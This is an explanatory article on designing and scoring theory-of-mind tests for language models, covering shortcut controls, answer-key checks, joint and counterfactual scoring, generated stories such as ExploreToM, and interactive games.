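The first safeguard is to randomise who paints first, independently of whom Carol sees. A model that always names the last colour is then right only about half the time. Steele and colleagues also compared accuracy between the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points between them, so it must have scored close to 100% in one order and about 73% in the other. Three 7-billion-parameter models did well in both orders.

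The second safeguard is to put two possible answers in every story, so that a model can't succeed by copying the only one mentioned. Suppose Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is really red, and the question is what Anna thinks Ben thinks. On questions like this, a 3B model scored 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours, because it tended to name the true one. The same model scored 94% when the story contained only one colour, so that version alone would have made it seem very good at second-order beliefs.

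These controls are easiest to apply to very simple stories. Steele and colleagues used a few templates and a small set of colours, and they describe their stories as controlled tests of a mechanism rather than a broad benchmark.

### An answer key that people agree with

A story can be free of shortcuts and still have a questionable right answer. Sclar and colleagues found this problem in ToMi, using a template that goes like this:

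1. Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and Liam is in the kitchen.
2. An object is in the basket.
3. Ethan leaves the front yard and enters the kitchen.
4. Oliver moves the object to another container.
5. Where does Ethan think the object is?

ToMi's answer is always "the basket", where Ethan last saw the object. Sclar and colleagues asked 20 people the question. When the object was a hat and the new container was a box, 80% of the answers matched ToMi's, but only 20% did when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, and Ethan is in the kitchen, so people probably assumed that he would see the apple being put there.

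The program that writes ToMi's stories picks objects and containers at random, on the assumption that they don't affect the answer. The story also never gives the basket's location. A reader has to infer that it is in the front yard because Oliver is there when he takes the object out of it, and has to know that ToMi's characters never change rooms unless the story includes the move. A model with good common sense could score lower here than one that ignores what a pantry is.

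Sclar and colleagues fixed this by adding a sentence about the container's location each time the story places or moves an object. After "The apple is in the basket", for example, the story continues "The basket is in the front yard." The apple story would also state that the pantry is in the front yard. That is a strange place for a pantry, but Ethan clearly can't see it from the kitchen. Designers could instead choose containers that suit the room, but they would have fewer combinations. Either way, they should ask people the questions again after repairing the stories.

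Human checks don't catch every bad answer. Kim and colleagues asked workers to verify the answers to FANToM's multiple-choice belief questions, and removed the 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong. A 2026 LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a doubtful answer that remained. Collin tells Elena about a family tradition, and Elena leaves. Nina then arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there. A model gave an answer that is at least as reasonable, which is that Collin believes she does know, because he has mistaken her for Elena.

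### Controls and balanced answers

Every false-belief story needs a true-belief version that differs as little as possible, as in Trott and colleagues' scenarios. Otherwise a model can succeed by always naming the object's first location, as it could on Kosinski's moved-object stories.

Shapira and colleagues wrote true-belief versions of Kosinski's mislabelled-container stories. Correcting the label alone would have left only one possible answer in the story, so they also had the character come looking for the other item. In a story about a bottle of beer labelled "beer", for example, Mark could come in looking for wine. But they note that the correct item is usually the last one mentioned, so a model that repeats the last item would pass. The control therefore also needs to mention the items in random order.

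A test should report scores on true and false beliefs separately. PsyPost's *scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how ai models understand truth* reports a test of 24 models in which users stated their beliefs. GPT-4o scored 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false, while DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. R1's average would be a little over 50%, which could be mistaken for guessing. The models often corrected the user's facts instead of confirming what the user believed, so this test doesn't measure the same skill as following a story. On ParaphrasedToMi, o1 did better on false beliefs than on true ones.

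Factual questions about where the object is now and where it was at first show whether a model has followed the story. They should not count towards the theory-of-mind score, because a model can answer them without considering anyone's beliefs. ToMi's questions about the object's current location include the word "really", which reveals the question type and also seems to have caused errors in one model. Flan-T5-XL did worse on these questions when Sclar and colleagues used it with SymbolicToM, but scored 96% once they removed "really". A plain "Where is the milk?" avoids both problems.

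Designers should balance the right answers within each kind of question, not only across the whole test. If every first-order answer were "yes" and every second-order answer were "no", the total would look balanced, but a model could get everything right by recognising the type of question. Balancing the answers within each kind requires designers to throw away surplus stories or write rarer ones.

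Soubki and Rambow also suggest including questions that nobody could answer from the story, which catches a model that always names some container. These should be a minority, because a test with many of them would reward a model for refusing to answer, as GPT-3.5 did in 2023 on most of the questions about two of the new plots.

### One inference in six formats

Even when a set of questions is balanced, a model can do well on it with a trick that works for only one question format. FANToM guards against this by asking about the same piece of information in six ways. In one of its conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever.

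| Question | Form of the answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free response | She doesn't know |
| The same question | Choice of two | She doesn't know |
| Who could correctly answer "What breed is Linda's dog?" | List | Linda, David, Sally |
| Could David answer it? (asked about each person) | Yes or no | Yes |
| Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | List | Linda, David, Sally |
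| Does Sally know this? (asked about each person) | Yes or no | Yes |

All six require the model to work out who heard what. The third and fourth are slightly harder than the last two because the model must also find the breed in the conversation.

Models in 2023 did much better on the two-choice questions about belief than on the list questions, although a reader who doesn't know who heard the news has no sound basis for choosing what Kailey believes. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got the list and all the yes/no answers right for 40.2% of the "who could answer" questions and 57.7% of the "who knows this" questions. People scored 90.6% on both.

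The formats also show which way a model errs. In 2023, models listed people who hadn't heard the information more often than they left out people who had. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced wrong inclusions but made omissions more common in most models. In the 2026 LessWrong post, newer models still tended to leave people out, sometimes because nobody in the conversation had explicitly confirmed that those people knew.

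Kim and colleagues also made the wrong answer to each belief question share more words with the conversation than the right one. "Golden retriever" appears in the conversation, so a model that matches words will choose it. This blocks one shortcut, but a trained model could learn to choose the option with less overlap instead. That might explain part of the large gain Sarangi and Salam saw after training on FANToM. Adding questions about people who did hear the news would block both shortcuts, since the option with more overlap would be correct for those questions.

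Free-response questions are the hardest to answer by elimination and the hardest to mark. Kim and colleagues converted each response and both possible answers into vectors, and counted the response as right if it was closer to the right answer. Nonsense, such as a string of repeated names, could pass this test, so they also measured how many words the response shared with the right answer. The LessWrong post used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, as the marker, which is better at handling unusual wording but can make mistakes.

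### Scoring linked questions together

Asking several linked questions helps only if the score reflects whether the answers fit together. One way is to give credit for a story only if every linked answer is right. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right and each story has four questions. If its errors are independent, it will get

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

of the stories completely right, or 41%. If it always makes its mistakes on the same stories, the figure is 80%. If the errors are spread over as many stories as possible, with one error in each, it is 20%. The average score is 80% in all three cases, so only the joint score can tell them apart.

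Shapira and colleagues report joint scores for three tests. On their expanded version of Kosinski's stories, GPT-4 answered 75% of single questions correctly and got every question right in 57% of stories. The table below covers the other two tests. One has 30 ToMi stories with six questions each, and the questions are rewritten as sentences to complete. The other has 44 stories, half containing a faux pas and half serving as controls in which nobody says anything wrong. In one faux pas story, two executives discuss how little they can pay a job candidate, not realising that he is sitting nearby. The "independent" column roughly estimates the joint score if a model's errors were unrelated.

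| Test | Model | Single questions (%) | Independent (%) | Complete stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, rewritten | GPT-3 | 62 | 2 | 10.3 |
| ToMi, rewritten | GPT-3.5 | 69 | 8 | 17.2 |
| Faux pas | GPT-3.5 | 73 | 28 | 25 |
| Faux pas | GPT-4 | 74 | 30 | 27 |
| Faux pas | Most common answer | 55 | 9 | 30 |

On the ToMi stories, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 73.3% of the first-order questions, 40.0% of the second-order questions, and all the factual questions about the present. But it answered every question correctly for only about one story in six. This is twice the rate expected if its errors were independent, which could mean that it understood some stories as a whole, but the difference is only two or three stories. The exact rate is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 27% for what seems to be the same measure.

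The bottom row shows why a joint score needs its own baseline. Always giving the most common answer gets 30% of the faux pas stories completely right, compared with 27% for GPT-4. Without this baseline, GPT-4's score might look like evidence of a modest ability.

FANToM's joint scores have risen a great deal since 2023, when GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 26.6% of the sets completely right, not counting the free response. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports 67.4% for GPT-5.5 and more than 60% for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tester did not train any of these models on the dataset. Humans score 87.5%. The newer figures come from a sample of 174 sets and a different marking method, and most of those models already have successors.

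The comparison with people is also less exact than it looks. Kim and colleagues didn't ask people the yes/no questions, which they considered redundant after the lists, so people had fewer chances to make a mistake. The 87.5% is 28 sets out of 32, so its margin of error is more than ten points. The 20-point gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Joint scoring magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the answers were wrong and each set had twelve questions, about 22% of the sets would contain a mistake, and a perfect reader would score about 78%. An all-or-nothing score can also hide progress, since a model that goes from answering half the questions correctly to nearly all of them may still get no complete set right. Kim and colleagues therefore report an intermediate score. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered every question about a given character correctly 59.2%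 of the time, more than twice its score on complete sets. Publishing scores for single questions, characters and complete sets lets readers see at which level a model's answers become inconsistent.

### Pairs of stories with opposite answers

Joint scoring checks whether a model's answers about one story are consistent, while a counterfactual pair checks whether its answer changes when it should. To make such pairs, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 find the words in a story that determine the answer, change them to flip the answer, and check the result. A model that relies on something the edit doesn't change, such as option length or the order of events, will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

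The quantity of interest is consistency, meaning the share of correctly answered originals for which the model also gets the rewritten version right. Readers often have only the two accuracies, *a* for the originals and *c* for the rewritten stories, but these are enough to set a minimum:

1. The model got a share 1 − *a* of the originals wrong.
2. At most, it got the rewritten versions of all of those right.
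3. The rest of its correct rewritten answers, at least *c* − (1 − *a*) = *a* + *c* − 1 of all pairs, must belong to originals that it also got right.
4. Dividing by *a* gives the minimum as a share of the correctly answered originals. A share can't be negative, so the minimum is zero if *a* + *c* is less than 1.

In one line,

consistency ≥ max(0, (*a* + *c* − 1)/*a*).

For the supervised model on OpenToM, *a* is 0.8314 and *c* is 0.6600, so the minimum is 0.4914/0.8314, or 0.59. For the reinforcement model, *a* is 0.8914 and *c* is 0.8124, so the minimum is 0.7038/0.8914, or 0.79.

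Consistency also has a maximum, which is *c*/*a* or 1, whichever is smaller, because the number of pairs the model gets completely right can't exceed the number of rewritten stories it gets right. Zhong and colleagues report only the minimum, but the maximum makes the comparison much more informative.

| Dataset | Model | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Minimum consistency | Maximum consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
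| OpenToM | Untrained | 45.00 | 46.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenToM | Supervised | 83.14 | 66.00 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| OpenToM | Reinforcement | 89.14 | 81.24 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| ToMATO | Untrained | 69.00 | 68.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| ToMATO | Supervised | 87.92 | 73.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| ToMATO | Reinforcement | 90.00 | 85.33 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The reinforcement model was almost certainly more consistent than the supervised model, because on both datasets its lowest possible consistency is about the same as the supervised model's highest. The untrained model's scores on OpenToM hardly changed after the rewriting, but its consistency there could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. A model that ignored the edits could produce the same scores.

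OpenToM had passed Zhong and colleagues' audit, so the pairs revealed a weakness that the audit's thresholds did not detect. The main drawback of using pairs is that small edits can leave the right answer unclear. Zhong and colleagues inspected the reinforcement model's remaining errors by hand and found that most came from such edits. People should check both versions of every pair.

The formula also assumes that both accuracies come from the same pairs. This may not be exactly true here, because the trained models' original scores match their scores on the full test sets, while the untrained model's differ by about 1.5 points. Researchers who have the paired answers can instead count how many pairs the model got completely right.

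A good set of pairs also includes edits that should not change the answer. Otherwise a model could score well by changing its answer whenever the story changes. Steele and colleagues tested both kinds of edit. When they changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the other colour in 99% of cases. When a story stated what someone believed, adding a sentence about what that person saw never changed the model's answer.

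### What to publish with the scores

Even a carefully designed test can contain a shortcut or a faulty answer that its designers missed. A few extra results make such problems easier for others to notice:

1. **The score of a small trained model.** Soubki and Rambow recommend always training one, either a small language model or a simpler statistical program. Only six of the 16 studies they surveyed reported a score after training. If the small model does unexpectedly well, the designers should look for patterns in the wording or revise the stories. Testing it on held-out plots as well would show whether it has learned something that works only on familiar ones.
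2. **A human score on the same questions.** Four of the 16 studies had none when Soubki and Rambow surveyed them. People should get the same instructions as the models, as they did for FANToM, and should answer the altered stories as well as the originals. The number of people and questions belongs next to the score.
3. **Scores with several prompts, and the date of the test.** Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQa when it simply chose an option and 72% when it reasoned first, while on ToMi reasoning raised its score from 70% to 73%. The date matters because a company's model can change. The same named version of GPT-4 scored 26.6% on FANToM's complete sets in June 2023 and 14.8% that October.
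4. **A comparison between public and private questions.** SocialIQa has a second test set that its creators have kept secret. Shapira and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on samples from both sets and found no significant difference, which they considered inconclusive. A large gap would have suggested that the models had memorised the public questions. The absence of one doesn't rule out training on similar material, which would help equally with both sets. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, and it weakens each time somebody sends the questions to a company's model.

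## Generated, adaptive and interactive tests

A fixed test becomes less useful as its questions spread, so some researchers generate new questions for each test. ExploreToM is a program that does this, and its published stories are only a sample of what it can produce. Other researchers replace the questions with a game that responds to the model's actions.

### How ExploreToM generates a story

Sclar and colleagues designed the program to find stories that a chosen model gets wrong. It works like this:

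1. A language model proposes a setting, with characters, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation. It proposes them all together, which makes oddities like ToMi's pantry in the front yard less likely.
2. The program builds a plot from a small set of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (by salting an apple, for example), and chat or pass on news. Someone can also watch in secret, or miss an event because they are distracted.
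3. After each action, hand-written rules update the true state of the world, each character's beliefs, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs. If Anne salts the apple while Noah is in the kitchen and Sally is out, the program records that Anne and Noah know about the salt and Sally doesn't. It takes the questions and answers directly from these records.
4. A search looks for plots on which the chosen model does badly.
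5. A language model rewrites the plot as natural prose, one action at a time so that the order stays the same.

The search extends a plot by three actions at a time and tests the model on each unfinished story *s*. It gives priority to the stories with the lowest value of

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*).

Here *g*(*s*) is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and *h*(*s*) is a small penalty for stories that are unlikely to meet the user's requirements, such as having three characters and two rooms. The program calculates *h*(*s*) by trying 50 random continuations and multiplying the share that break the requirements by 0.1. If the model gets 40% of the questions right and 20 of the 50 continuations break the requirements, *f* is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44.

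This search uses a standard method called A*. Sclar and colleagues compared it with generating stories at random and keeping the hardest, using the same number of tests of the model. The stories from the search were only 2 percentage points harder, though they were also slightly shorter.

Rewriting made the stories less reliable. In a human check, answers matched the key on 99% of questions about the bare plots, but on only 89% of questions about the rewritten stories. Sclar and colleagues therefore use the bare plots for testing and keep the rewritten stories for training.

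### Scores on stories chosen to be hard

The program's best-known results, from December 2024, are scores of 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Each model received 18 scores, one for each set of permitted actions, and these were the lowest. GPT-4o's highest was 77%. The program also selected the stories because the model failed on them, so the 9% doesn't estimate GPT-4o's general accuracy on questions about beliefs.

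On a broader sample that included second-order questions, GPT-4o scored 61% on stories selected to be difficult for it, 68% on those selected to be difficult for Llama, and 74% on those selected to be difficult for Mixtral. Models' scores are therefore comparable only if all the models are tested on the same stories.

Newer models do much better on easier stories of this kind. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) used a version of the program without the search or the rewriting. Four leading models from 2025 answered every question correctly for 77% to 84% of the false-belief items. Some of the improvement must come from dropping the search, so these scores don't show how these models would do on stories selected to be hard for them.

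### New stories, old rules

A model can't pass a newly generated test by remembering the answers, but it can still learn how the generator works. In ExploreToM, everyone in a room notices everything that happens there unless the story mentions a distraction. A model trained on ExploreToM stories can apply the same rule to every new one, along with any shortcuts, such as those Zhong and colleagues' audit found. The code and a large set of stories are public, so later models may have been trained on them.

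More kinds of action would make the stories less predictable, but someone has to write the rules for each kind by hand. Sclar and colleagues reduce this work by grouping actions that affect beliefs in the same way. For example, peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both visibly change the apple, so one rule covers both. A model that has learned the rule therefore faces the same problem in both cases.

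Testing a model on a type of action left out of its training stories would be a better check than changing the names and objects. Sclar and colleagues left secret watchers and distracted characters out of the stories they used to train ExploreToM-8B. Testing the model on stories with those characters could show whether it had learned to work out who knows what, or had learned only that people know what happens in the room they are in.

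### Whether harder stories still test theory of mind

Hu and colleagues argue that making theory-of-mind tests harder can stop them from measuring theory of mind. As models improve, researchers need more complicated stories to make them fail. The models may then fail because of the story's length, the number of characters or an unfamiliar word, in which case the test measures general reasoning.

ExploreToM's own results support this objection. About half of its questions have an answer that depends on whose mind the question is about. The others would get the same answer whichever character they asked about, so a model only has to keep track of the facts. On the stories that the search found, models did worse on the questions that needed only the facts:

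| Model | Answer depends on the character (%) | Answer is the same for everyone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49 | 31 |
| Mixtral | 45 | 26 |

The search targeted wrong answers of any kind, and many of the errors it found had little to do with differing beliefs. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models may need to get better at tracking facts before they can reason reliably about minds.

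Hu and colleagues also point out that writing new questions doesn't prevent "training away", because a company can train its model on those too. A generator can always replace the stories that a company has trained on, but the new stories follow the same rules.

There is still a good case for harder tests. Simple false-belief stories no longer distinguish between the best models, and the transparent-container stories exposed errors that the original stories had not. Hu and colleagues themselves accept very demanding tests for a product that could cause emotional or physical harm. A company releasing such a product needs to know if it fails, even if the cause is the length of a story rather than a misunderstood belief.

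A researcher studying theory of mind does need to know the cause, and could start by reporting ExploreToM's two kinds of question separately.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Even a well-designed set of questions doesn't test how a model uses its answers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for this reason in *Position* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025). They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what someone will do, from functional theory of mind, which is responding well to it. We expect a person who can predict what someone will do to use that prediction when responding, but a language model might not.

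Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured how far each model fell short of the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*r*ₜ* − *r*ₜ),

where *T* is the number of rounds, *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t* and *r*ₜ* is the reward from the best play. Winning every round gives a regret of 0, and playing at random gives about 1. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to predict the partner's move.

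| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 could predict that its opponent would play rock again, but chose its own moves almost at random. Random play is sensible against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it makes no sense against one that has played rock fifty times in a row.

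One possible explanation is that the model didn't have its prediction in its context when it chose a move. Riemer and colleagues tested this with a newer model, Llama-3 70B, by telling it what the partner was about to do. They also added two games. In the battle of the sexes, players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

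| Game | Llama-3 70B, told the partner's move | Simple program, not told |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Battle of the sexes | 1.34 | 0.21 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.84 | 0.09 |

The figures are regret per round, so lower is better. The simple program did better in all three games, although it had to discover the payoffs by playing.

The smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had the opposite problem. In rock, paper, scissors, it beat a fixed partner more reliably than it could have by following its own predictions. But when the partner's moves depended on the model's, it did little better than random, with a regret of 0.91. In the prisoner's dilemma, its regret against such a partner was 4.79, which is hard to explain because the listed payoffs would limit regret to about 3 if the partner simply copied the model's last move.

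These models are now old, and Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuned models could easily solve such simple games. Their results are still a good reason to measure prediction and action separately. Muchovej and colleagues found a related inconsistency in GPT-4o, whose explanations of people's actions didn't fit its own predictions.

### Creating a belief instead of describing one

Slater and colleagues' main experiment, from June 2026, reverses the Sally-Anne test by giving the model a goal, such as making Sally believe the milk is in the fridge when it is in the pantry. The model must do this by moving objects and sending characters from room to room. The characters go where they are sent and otherwise only watch.

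The 600 tasks cover five settings, including a hospital and a wedding, and each task has a matching version with a story and questions. Some tasks combine two or three goals, and some involve second-order beliefs. The table shows success on the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

| Model | Answering questions (%) | Acting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
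| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

Among the four stronger models, Gemini was best at answering questions and worst at acting, while GPT-5 was the reverse. GPT-5's answers also only weakly predicted whether it would achieve a goal. It achieved 82% of the goals for which it had answered every question correctly, and 73% of the rest.

Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may make them better at tasks where they act as agents. Acting might also be easier in one respect, because the model can choose a simple plan, whereas the questions are about a story it didn't write.

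GPT-5 was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag display and had passed two practice tasks. Slater and colleagues report that the setting affected people less than it affected the models. But GPT-5's false-belief scores varied by only about four percentage points between settings, roughly what chance would produce with 88 tasks per setting.

### Choosing the same word

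*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether two copies of a model can choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy plays someone with a particular job. For example, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The right choice is a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players, and it depends on who knows what.

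| Who knows the other's job? | Expected word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It relates to both jobs |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't adapt to the tailor, but the tailor can adapt to the surgeon |
| Neither | bicycle | It relates to neither job |

Each player also knows what the other knows. Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten such pairs of jobs, with three prompts. If both players guessed, they would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time.

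Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time when one or both players knew the other's job. When neither did, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew. Usually, the mistake was that the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", even though the surgeon had no reason to think of tailoring.

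Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models can handle the whole task. This conclusion rests mainly on the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also wrote the pairs of jobs and the words, so the intended answers may have been easier for it to identify. The researchers haven't yet tested people, who might not all choose "bicycle" either.

### Winning without modelling the partner

Models can take shortcuts in interactive tests too. In the word game, two copies of a model that always chose the first word in alphabetical order would match every time without considering what anyone knew. Rocca and colleagues guard against this by separately counting matches on the expected word. No single type of word is expected in all three conditions, so a model with a fixed preference can't succeed in all of them.

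Riemer and colleagues offer a way to check whether a game requires adaptation at all. Pick two partners at random, work out the best strategy against one, and measure its regret against the other. If the average is zero, a single strategy works against everyone. With partners that never change their move, the payoffs give these results:

- In rock, paper, scissors, the three equally likely cases have regrets of 0, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.
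- In the battle of the sexes, the four cases have regrets of 0, 0, 7 and 10, for an average of 4.25.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, the average is 0. Defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 against a partner who always cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 against one who always defects.

A program that always defected would therefore get a perfect score in the third game without responding to its partner's moves. The game tests adaptation only if the partner reacts to the player.

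A shared convention can also be mistaken for understanding. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which Alice and Bob know four secret keywords. Each round, Alice gives hints to three of them in a secret order. Bob and Eve both try to work out the order, but Eve doesn't know the keywords, so Alice has to find hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't.

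A baseline program takes its hints from a table of word similarities and has no representation of the other players. When it played both Alice and Bob, it beat every language model tested. But when it played Bob in ten games with hints from a human Alice, it interpreted too many hints incorrectly and lost every game. Human Bobs had won four of those ten games. The best language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won about 17% of its games.

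ExploreToM-8B, which was trained on false-belief stories, also lost every game as Bob. Its games were slightly shorter than those of the same model without that training, so the training didn't help here.

Lupu and colleagues also asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. All but one expected Eve to be right in nearly every round, although she was right only about half the time. They expected this even in the first round, when she had no earlier hints and a 1 in 24 chance of guessing correctly. The final score would not have revealed this mistake.

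A good result with a human partner doesn't show that a model understood that person. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) examined 25 works on language models. They found no experiment that compared a model's prediction of a real person's response to a chosen move with the person's actual response.

A proposed negotiation experiment is meant to fill the gap. The model first predicts how likely a person is to accept each of two messages, a concession and a repeated offer with a justification. The researchers then send one at random. To pass, the model has to predict better than two simpler programs, one that uses only how often people accept each message and one that is given the conversation but not the message. The first comparison is needed because a model could otherwise do well just by predicting that concessions usually work.

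Better predictions might not lead to better decisions. Jiang and Wang cite a 2014 study of an educational game in which a model that predicted learners' responses more accurately led to a less effective teaching strategy.
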